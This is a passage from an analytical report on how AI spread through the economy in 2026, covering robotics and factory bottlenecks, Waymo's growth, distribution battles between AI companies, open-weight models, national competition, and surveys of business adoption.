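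Physical practice is slow too. The essay *When Bits Hit Atoms* points out that real-world experiments can't simply be reset and that adding computers doesn't make them run faster. A model can attempt a programming exercise 10,000 times in parallel. If a robot needs 20 seconds to pick up a glass, 10,000 attempts take more than two days, plus time to clean up any broken glasses. A hundred robots could do it in about half an hour, so the problem gets easier as companies deploy more of them. But customers won't want many robots until they are useful, and until then the companies must pay for the practice themselves.

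### Waymo's route from a demonstration to a service

The driverless taxi is the clearest case so far of an AI with a body that has found paying customers. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. In 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through ordinary traffic in Austin with no one else in the car. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2026 the service is growing quickly. On one day in September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added an area almost as large as New York City in less than a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

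The best figures on rides come from California, where companies have to report them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Together, these figures imply about 24 rides per car per day.

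Bloomberg's estimates for all cities add up to at least 3,600 cars, which would make about 600,000 trips a week at the Californian rate. The 4 million trips a month in Herger's headline would require 37 trips per car per day, so either the fleet is much larger than 3,600 or the true number of trips is lower.

Only part of the 11 years was a delay in deployment, because for much of that time the cars couldn't yet handle enough situations safely. The six years since the Phoenix launch are more informative about that delay. Waymo could copy improved software to every car overnight, but it also had to buy the cars, fit their sensors, find places to charge and clean them, and satisfy regulators. A far more capable AI might have learned to drive much sooner, but it would still have needed the cars.

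Running a physical service also brings costs that a chatbot doesn't have. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drive in California carry no passenger, because the cars have to reach the next customer or return to a depot. Even so, a few thousand cars may already be affecting drivers' incomes. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause, but it suggests that AI in a body can affect a local labour market long before the effect shows up in national statistics.

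### Borrowed hands

An AI can get physical work done without robots by telling people what to do. A worker with a camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler while an AI looked at the parts and explained each step. Laboratory technicians could run experiments that an AI had planned. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, expect AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of a rapid expansion of industry, and argue that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

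That is far more than the 1.85 times from moving every remote worker into an on-site job. To reach ten times, each on-site worker would also have to become more than five times as productive. Better instructions would help a beginner a lot, but an experienced bricklayer already knows what to do and is limited mainly by how fast a person can lay bricks. Gains of that size would need new machines and new ways of building, such as making most of a house in a factory. AI could design the machines and methods, but people would first have to build the factories. Tenfold growth in a few years therefore seems very optimistic, though doubling or tripling output in some industries does not.

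An AI could also act in the physical world by operating machines remotely. Patel argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, because a person can learn quite quickly to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. If the hardware is good enough for a human operator, an AI that learned as well as a human could use it too. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely.

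If Patel and Binder are right, the 37% limit could rise. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so every new robot that a person could steer this way would let a bodiless AI do some on-site work. Binder also argues that any AI able to do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and quick control needed to operate a robot.

Binder notes that remote control has been worthwhile only when a person could not be there. If steering a robot were nearly as good as using one's own hands, companies in rich countries could long ago have hired people abroad to run warehouses and clean offices remotely. They mostly haven't, which suggests that remote-controlled robots are still slower, clumsier or more expensive than a person on the spot. A better learner would therefore solve a large part of the problem, as Patel says, but probably not all of it. Fine finger work may also need better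 robot hands.

### Robots that build robots

The most ambitious reply is that robots could make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar's second stage is the fully autonomous factory, where robots replace all human labour. They estimate that, with today's physical technology, such factories and the machines they depend on could copy themselves about once a year. In the third stage, tiny machines would assemble things atom by atom and could copy themselves in days or weeks.

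In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same three stages and the case for output that doubles every week. At that rate, output would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks, so energy or materials would soon run short. Nobody has built general-purpose machines that can do this, although bacteria show that something very small can copy itself quickly. The second stage is easier to test because it relies on machines that already exist.

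Binder has done the most detailed calculation of how fast an economy could grow if machines replaced human workers. The calculation uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computer chips, which other industries in the tables can make, and then works out the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. With 2017 production methods, output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

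Today, with too few workers to staff many extra factories, Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. These figures refer to the physical quantity of goods, which Binder doesn't convert into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

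This requires no new science, and machines don't have to do every job. If people still had to do one in every 20 factory tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could work on that one.

The estimate is weakest for the early years, because the yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of factories, and today's economy makes far too few robots and machine tools. In Binder's own simulation of the transition, total output takes several years to double. Electricity takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

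#### Gears, power and permits

Denain and Rivière considered how many robots manufacturers could initially build if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and money was not a constraint. The tightest limit they found was the supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire current output of reducers, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times as many as in 2025.

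Other companies could learn to make reducers, which are much easier to make than computer chips. Building a factory would take six to nine months in China at best and at least two years in most Western countries, while converting an existing car plant would take six to ten months. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

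Past emergencies support a similar pace. When the United States entered the Second World War, annual growth in its fighter plane production rose from 1.25 times to 2.8 times. The government also paid to build a synthetic rubber industry, which went from almost nothing to full scale in four years. These cases may understate how fast robot production would grow, because the potential profits would be enormous. They may also overstate it, because wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks.

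Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI, so the two forecasts are closer than they first appear. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers and managers run everything and that robots don't help to build robots. But ten million robots would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Even if they worked day and night at a person's speed, they would do the work of only about 42 million people with 40-hour weeks. So the number of robots could grow very quickly for several years while most physical work continued much as before.

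Energy supply would be slower to expand than gear production. Factories that doubled every year would soon outgrow an electricity supply that took four years to double, unless they used much less power for each product or took it from other users. Raw materials matter less to Binder's result, because mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year.

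As Dourado objects, none of these figures include the time it takes to get permission for a power station. Binder replies that a place that banned robots would lose business to its neighbours, and that some country would always allow them. This is convincing for factories, which can go almost anywhere, but less so for power lines or a copper mine, which have to go where the users or the copper are. Binder accepts that regulation would slow things down but doesn't estimate by how much, so a doubling time of one or two years is best read as what machines could do without regulatory delays.

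China's government supports "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines. According to *China's Embodied AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the government has commercial motives but also sees embodiment as a path to AGI and an alternative to American companies' reliance on large models. The policy thus rests partly on Tan and Jaiswal's claim that intelligence needs a body. Even if that claim is wrong, China could benefit from the policy because it would still have the factories that make these machines.

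China already has several advantages in making robots. Chinese companies can build factories in less than half the usual time in the West, and parts makers and robot makers are often in the same industrial clusters, so they can change designs quickly. Unitree has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots, and Chinese manufacturers sell them for less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country might reach AGI later than its rivals but still be the first to build an industry around it. Binder points out that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. An American company that reached AGI first could lose much of its lead while waiting for its factories, especially if Chinese companies had a comparable model by the time the factories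 opened.

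## Does reaching users matter more than having the best model?

Because a chatbot needs no factories, its maker can offer a better version to the whole world on the day it is ready. But people still have to find it, pay for it and get permission to use it at work. Google and Microsoft can skip much of this because they already have customers. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very large without owning a phone operating system or an office suite.

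### How a model gets to its users

If a phone opens an assistant when its owner holds down a button, the owner can use that assistant without choosing it, and many people won't look for another. Companies pay a lot for such defaults. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the American antitrust case against Google.

Bundled prices have a similar effect in offices. Suppose an office suite costs a firm $40 a month per employee, or $50 with an assistant included, and a rival sells a better assistant for $20. The rival's assistant has to be worth at least $10 a month more per employee than the bundled one. If the firm already pays the $50 because it wants the security software in the same bundle, the rival's assistant has to be worth at least $20 more. Microsoft sells such a bundle, called E7, which combines its assistant,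 Copilot, with security products and a tool for managing AI agents. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), it has millions of paid seats.

Existing contracts also help a company reach users. A hospital that buys from a new supplier has to find out where patient data will go, negotiate terms and perhaps wait months for a committee to approve the purchase. If it already rents computers from Amazon, it can often add a model to the same bill under terms its lawyers have approved.

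The company that supplies a firm's email and documents also has the data that an assistant needs. For example, an assistant with access to the firm's mailbox can look up when a client agreed to a new deadline, but a more capable assistant without access can only guess.

### Google catches up with ChatGPT

Google has had Android, Chrome and its search engine since before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI had none of these products to help it reach users, but by January 2026 more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so Google's control of distribution was not enough to keep a new competitor from gaining a large audience.

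Google has since gained users quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The measurement company Comscore estimated that between January and June, Gemini's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven assistants rose from 17% to 30%, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose its sample sizes.

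InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026) gives worldwide estimates for the end of May from another research company, Sensor Tower.

| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |

The shares seem to come from adding up every assistant's users, so a person who uses two assistants counts twice. They also depend on whose count is used. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 950 million Gemini users in July. With that number in the table, ChatGPT's share would be about 41% and Gemini's about 36%.

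Sensor Tower's analysts attribute Gemini's growth to its inclusion in Google's other products. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans explains why that would work now when it did not in 2023. About half a dozen organisations have models of roughly equal ability and most users can't tell the products apart, so competition moves to brand and distribution. Evans mentions the common comparison with Netscape, the early web browser that lost to the one Microsoft shipped with Windows. On this account, Google's distribution became a large advantage only once its model was good enough.

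Some of ChatGPT's losses had causes other than model quality or distribution. InternetUA reports that some users lost trust in the service after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US defence department in February. Advertisements also annoyed people, and by May about 17% of daily users were seeing them.

A billion monthly users is also a poor measure of how much people use the app, because someone who opens it once a month counts as much as someone who works in it all day. Alphabet gave no figures for daily use or paid subscriptions. Evans points out that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only about 5% paid.

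On October 9, Google removed two of the three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only the lightest, Flash-Lite. If the app keeps growing at the same pace, most free users probably don't care much about model quality.

### Where the better model won

Business customers do seem to care how good the model is. Anthropic sells mainly to firms and programmers, and in February Evans wrote that it had almost no recognition among consumers. Yet its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The number of firms paying it more than $100,000 a year grew from 950 to 11,900 in about a year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Programmers can often test a model's work within minutes, so they are unusually quick to notice a better one.

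Users also notice when models get worse. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 45% in the third, which is still very fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. It also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull, so model quality may not explain all of the slowdown.

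Anthropic still relied on its competitors to reach customers. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Those companies could in principle push their own models instead, but Amazon and Google make money when Claude does well because they own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026), and with that growth it has little reason to turn away customers who prefer Claude.

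In June an analyst at the research firm Emarketer said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (MediaPost, *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). That looks too harsh given Sensor Tower's figure of 245 million monthly users. Sensor Tower's analysts credit Claude's reputation as a work tool, which suggests that success in the workplace can bring in consumers without default placement.

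Microsoft's experience is almost the reverse. It had the best channel into offices from the start, with Word and Excel already on people's computers. Yet a year ago Copilot had fewer than a fifth as many daily users as it has now, according to Millward. Microsoft did not say how many there are.

In the long run Microsoft may not need the best model. About 90% of Copilot queries now go through an automatic mode that picks a model for each task, weighing quality, speed and cost, and employees may not know which model answered. If most office work goes through this kind of system, a company with a slightly better model will gain only the tasks that Microsoft's software sends it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that models are "an input" (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Microsoft sells the software that runs on top of the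 models, so it would benefit if models became cheap and interchangeable.

### Engineers, apps and devices

A firm that has bought a model may get little from it until someone fits it into the firm's work. Microsoft has set up a division called Frontier Co. to place its own engineers with customers. At an insurer, such an engineer might connect the model to the claims database, decide which payments it may approve, and learn from the staff which records are out of date. This addresses models' lack of such unwritten knowledge. Although Microsoft can copy a model at will, this approach is slow because it has to hire each engineer.

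Microsoft also relies on about 500,000 partner firms to sell and install its products. Wayne Roye, who runs one of them, told Millward that building a system that solves the same problem for many customers is more valuable than tailoring agents to each one. If enough problems are alike, installation gets cheaper with practice. Nadella still calls selling AI to ordinary businesses "a decadelong thing". That is a surprisingly long time for a seller to predict, although he was also criticizing rivals that depend on a few huge customers.

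OpenAI has tried to build its own ways of reaching users. Evans lists two app platforms, a browser, a social video app and a device project with Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone. If enough people bought the device, OpenAI would have a default position that no rival could take away.

Evans doubts that the app platforms will lock anyone in. Developers once had to write for Windows because the users were there, and users bought Windows because of the programs. A developer today can offer the same service in both ChatGPT and Gemini, and have an AI write the second version.

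OpenAI also sells to governments. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had partnerships with 11 countries by January. In Estonia it put a version of ChatGPT into every secondary school, and OpenAI says more than 60% of teachers there use it weekly.

### Are the users the problem?

OpenAI justified this programme by pointing to a "capability overhang", which *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as the gap between what AI tools can do and what most people do with them. To measure it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Heavy users got almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI employees averaged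 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

These figures are weak evidence that ordinary users are missing out. Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model does, not how useful the answer is. Heavy spreadsheet users also do far more with spreadsheets than the median user does, and someone who wants a recipe doesn't need ten minutes of machine reasoning. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but keen employees might be more likely to do both.

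Among people who used ChatGPT's business version at least monthly, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning. Some users are overlooking useful tools, but more than four fifths had tried each one.

Sources also use "capability overhang" to mean different things. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. George Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) uses it for the gap between those who are taking advantage of AI and everybody else. More user training and practice might close a gap in use, but they won't help much with a gap in value if the model makes too many mistakes or its work takes too long to check.

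All of the people making this argument in early 2026 had something to sell.

- Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries.
- Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported hearing the phrase again and again at the Davos meeting of business and political leaders (Fortune (2026)).
- Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said that workers give AI tasks that are too small or far too big (Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026)).
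- Fidji Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, predicted that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into useful products. Simo was in charge of OpenAI's products.

The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that Nadella had made a similar case for Microsoft shortly before. If users are the bottleneck, the remedy is to sell them more software and training.

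Evans, who doesn't sell a chatbot, thinks that talk of a gap lets people avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a regular need. A better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week. Few people used the "thinking" models until ChatGPT began choosing them automatically, which partly supports both views. People were missing something useful, but OpenAI could fix that without teaching them to choose the right model.

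### When a company can't or won't supply everyone

The comparison with Netscape fails on cost, because one more copy of a browser cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas every chatbot answer takes computing power. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or about 48 cents for each dollar of its $11.6 billion in revenue. Tully reports that it has signed contracts for $630 billion of future capacity and must pay for 70% of that even if it doesn't find the customers to use it.

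Reaching a billion people who don't pay therefore brings costs as well as benefits. According to Evans, OpenAI hopes that advertising will pay for giving these users its more expensive models, and that better models will get them to use ChatGPT more. Google has instead cut back what it offers free accounts. It gave no reason, but cost is the obvious one.

Price also limits what paying customers get. Microsoft has begun to charge small businesses for some Copilot features by usage, with a default limit of 4,000 credits per user each month. Resellers can lower that limit to zero. An employee's access to a capable agent may then depend on a limit that someone else set to save money.

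Companies sometimes hold a model back. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest frontier model, to a group of trusted cyber defenders first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had reason to worry about misuse, since it estimated, according to Nolan, that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

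A company loses less revenue by holding back its best model when computing power is scarce, because it can sell the same capacity to users of its older models. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is acting out of caution or commercial convenience. In either case, companies compete for users with the best models they are willing to sell, which may not be the best models that exist.

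### Cheap models that anyone can download

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the models on their own computers and train them further. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting such models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), these companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

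The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but for many tasks the gap hardly matters. Suppose a firm uses AI to sort a million customer messages a month. The best model costs $10,000 and sorts 97% correctly, while a downloadable one costs $1,000 and sorts 95% correctly. The cheaper model makes 20,000 more mistakes but saves $9,000, so it is the better choice unless a mistake costs the firm more than 45 cents. Misfiling a complaint about a late delivery probably costs less than that, though a mistake in other work, such as reading medical scans, can cost far more.

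The committee chairs see the trend as a security risk, and want to bar these models from federal contract work and build up American alternatives. This gives them a reason to stress how far the trend has gone, and a few well-known examples don't show how common it is. But Nadella also says that business customers now ask whether they can own the weights and control their costs. The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. If so, a cheap model that a firm builds into its systems early may stay in use after better ones arrive.

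### Countries

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that for nations, spreading a general-purpose technology widely through the economy matters more than inventing it first. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new machinery across its industries, and it became the leading economy.

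In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to AGI. They expect models to improve at about the same pace in rival countries, because hundreds of thousands of specialists in private companies can't keep a secret. In 2025 they judged China to be at most 6 to 12 months behind in models, but well behind the United States in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They considered these strengths the real American advantage, which no government could copy quickly.

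In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan called "AI Plus", which calls for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Targets like these could be met without much change to the economy, since a person who asks a phone about the weather might count as much towards them as a factory that reorganised its production around AI, even though the factory would matter much more.

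OpenAI's comparison of countries has a similar weakness. Paying subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use more reasoning on average than those in many richer countries. But OpenAI notes that $20 a month is a lot in poorer countries, so only the keenest users there may subscribe. Their usage is therefore weak evidence of how far AI has spread through, for example, the Pakistani economy.

The usual reply to Ding's argument is that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country with a six-month head start would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival began to accelerate. Some companies are planning on something like this. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Kapoor and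 Narayanan concede that AI that improves AI could have some sudden effects, even if adoption stayed slow.

#### When a lead grows

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents a model of two competing economies that is consistent with both views. The leader and the follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have to run it. Copying and competition shrink the leader's advantage, but feedback enlarges it because better AI is easier to deploy, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware.

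A simplified version shows how much the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose the follower removes 20% of the leader's technology lead and 20% of its deployment lead every year. Deployment experience adds 10% of the deployment lead to the technology lead, and the technology lead adds some percentage of its own size to the deployment lead.

| Percentage of the technology lead added to the deployment lead each year | Both leads in the long run |
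|---|---|
| 30% | shrink by 2.7% a year |
| 40% | stay the same |
| 50% | grow by 2.4% a year |

The leads grow if the product of the two feedbacks (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05) exceeds the product of the two losses (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). No AI improves itself in this example, and either lead would fade without the other. Sytsma likewise finds that self-improving AI is enough to make a lead permanent but isn't necessary. If the technology lead also added 25% of its own size each year, that gain would exceed the 20% lost to copying, even without any contribution from deployment.

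Scarce hardware holds the leader back at first, because a better model is of little use without the chips to run it. But if the leader's profits let it build data centres faster than the follower can, the same scarcity keeps the follower out.

Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran the full model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into an enormous one. The follower did much better when it acted while the gap was small. It could often delay or prevent a lead based on deployment and investment, but once a lead came from self-improving AI, it could usually do little.

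In the model, AGI is assumed to fully replace human workers and countries are assumed to deploy it reliably, which leaves out many of the obstacles that Ding's argument relies on. An appendix drops the first assumption, and a lasting lead is still possible. Allowing for unreliable AI would be harder, because the country that deployed it fastest might also have the most mistakes to fix.

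## How widely is AI used in late 2026, and what has it changed?

A target such as China's 90% penetration rate is hard to judge because "using AI" can mean several things. Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI assistant for all 100 employees. In a given month, 40 people open it at least once, mostly to reword emails, and five use it for hours every day. A survey could truthfully put the firm's rate of AI use at 100%, 40% or 5%, depending on whether it counted access, monthly use or heavy daily use. None of these figures measures whether the firm files more tax returns per employee than before.

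The best recent figures are mostly American, and some are a year old.

| Measure | People | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 78% of workers are at firms that use some kind of AI (November 2025) | 56% of firms on one payments platform paid for an AI product (September 2026) |
| Any use | 41% of workers use generative AI for their job (November 2025) | 25% used AI in the previous two weeks (early October 2026) |
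| Depth of use | 12% of workers use it daily (November 2025) | 57% of firms with AI use it in three business functions or fewer (winter 2025–26) |
| Results | 86% of surveyed Claude users say they work faster (spring 2026) | Nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's productivity or employment (early 2026) |

The figures for workers' access and use come from surveys that Allen (2026) compared for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The share of workers using generative AI had risen by nearly ten percentage points in a year, so it may be about half by now. The payments figure for firms comes from Benaich (2026), *AI adoption in 2026*, and covers customers of the company Ramp. The 25% comes from the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, which Kent Applied tracks in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

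### Why surveys of the same economy disagree

At the end of 2025, the Census survey found that 18% of American firms used AI, while a survey of executives estimated that 78% of workers were at firms that used it. Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, and these employ 56%.

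Different measures of AI use can give very different figures and all be correct. In an economy of 99 shops with five employees each and one company with 505, if the company and nine of the shops use AI, then 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ 55% of all workers. If 40% of the workers at those firms use it, the rate among all workers is 22%.

Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census results up to October, when 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

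The measured rate of AI use also depends on the wording of the question. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the rate rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. A furniture maker that used AI only to write job adverts would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. In manufacturing, the new wording more than doubled the rate.

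Unlike that jump, the rise since then is growth. With the new wording, the rate went from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Most of the increase came after early May, because the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate between 17% and 20% from December until then.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, which matches Ramp's figure and is more than twice the Census rate. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm, so the Census figure is the better guide to American firms as a whole. McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten is even less representative, because the survey's 1,719 respondents come from 97 countries and 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

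Employers and workers can also give different accounts of AI use in the same workplace. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares two European surveys from 2024, one of firms and one of workers. Slovenian firms reported using AI about as often as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported using it about half as often as workers in those countries. Employees may not know that their company's fraud filter uses AI, or may use chatbots without their manager knowing.

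### What people do with it

Company records avoid some of these problems. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The messages were sent six months after each organisation signed up. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones.

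The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for its enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it grew about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total increase. This is good evidence that firms use AI more after adopting it, but weaker evidence that they benefit, since the total also rises when a model gives longer answers to the same questions. Most of the researchers who produced these figures work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

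In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude by what they produced. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and draft emails (7%). How much people delegated depended on the product. In the chat app and Cowork, a tool for office work, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is mainly for programmers, the median conversation of this kind took a single instruction.

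Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Besides the 86% who said they worked faster, 82% said they could take on a wider range of work and 69% said the quality of their work had improved. But about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The analysis also left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, which probably favored people who already found AI useful. Self-reports of speed can also be wrong, as METR's first trial with developers showed.

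The Census survey gives a more typical picture. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that firms with AI most commonly used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two thirds of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, not to take them over.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In this sample, 69% of firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

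Such light use could not have a large effect even if the AI were excellent. If someone with a 40-hour week gets twice as much done during those 1.5 hours, their weekly output rises by less than 4%, and if they get a quarter more done, it rises by about 1%. A manager could easily miss a gain that small among ordinary ups and downs. It is therefore not surprising that nine in ten executives reported no effect over the previous three years.

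The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, output rising 0.8% and jobs falling 0.7%. The productivity forecast is modest, given that they could see how quickly the models were improving. It comes to about half a percentage point a year, between the estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel.

### Faster tasks, similar firms

The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October, describes gains that shrink at each step from task to job, team, organisation and economy. It reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, but only a quarter have reorganised their work around it. Only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the research. The conclusion that firms should invest more in making AI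 work suits the sponsor's interests, which also makes the low figures more credible.

The institute's best example is software. Developers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. This roughly matches the speed formula for automated steps. If writing code takes 35% of the time needed to release a program, tripling the speed of that step cuts the total time to 0.65 + 0.35/3, or about 77% of the original. A firm could then release about 30% more software, or 54% more if coding were instant.

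In the Axios article *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that one guest at a private dinner for human resources executives had inherited a $10 million AI bill and no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Peck also reports that banks are holding back because they fear hacks, or having to pay when an agent buys something the customer didn't want. Better models would reduce these risks, but someone would still have to decide who is liable for the ones that remain.

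Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who sees no financial payoff outside the technology industry. Revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat across the S&P 500 index of large listed companies, excluding the seven biggest technology firms. Those figures would also be flat if higher costs or something else had offset a small benefit from AI. Several of the other people Peck quotes make money by advising companies on change or recruiting executives, so they have reason to blame management.

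Firms that do reorganise seem to get more out of AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved redesigning roles and workplaces around it. Satisfied customers may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews show what is possible more than what is typical.

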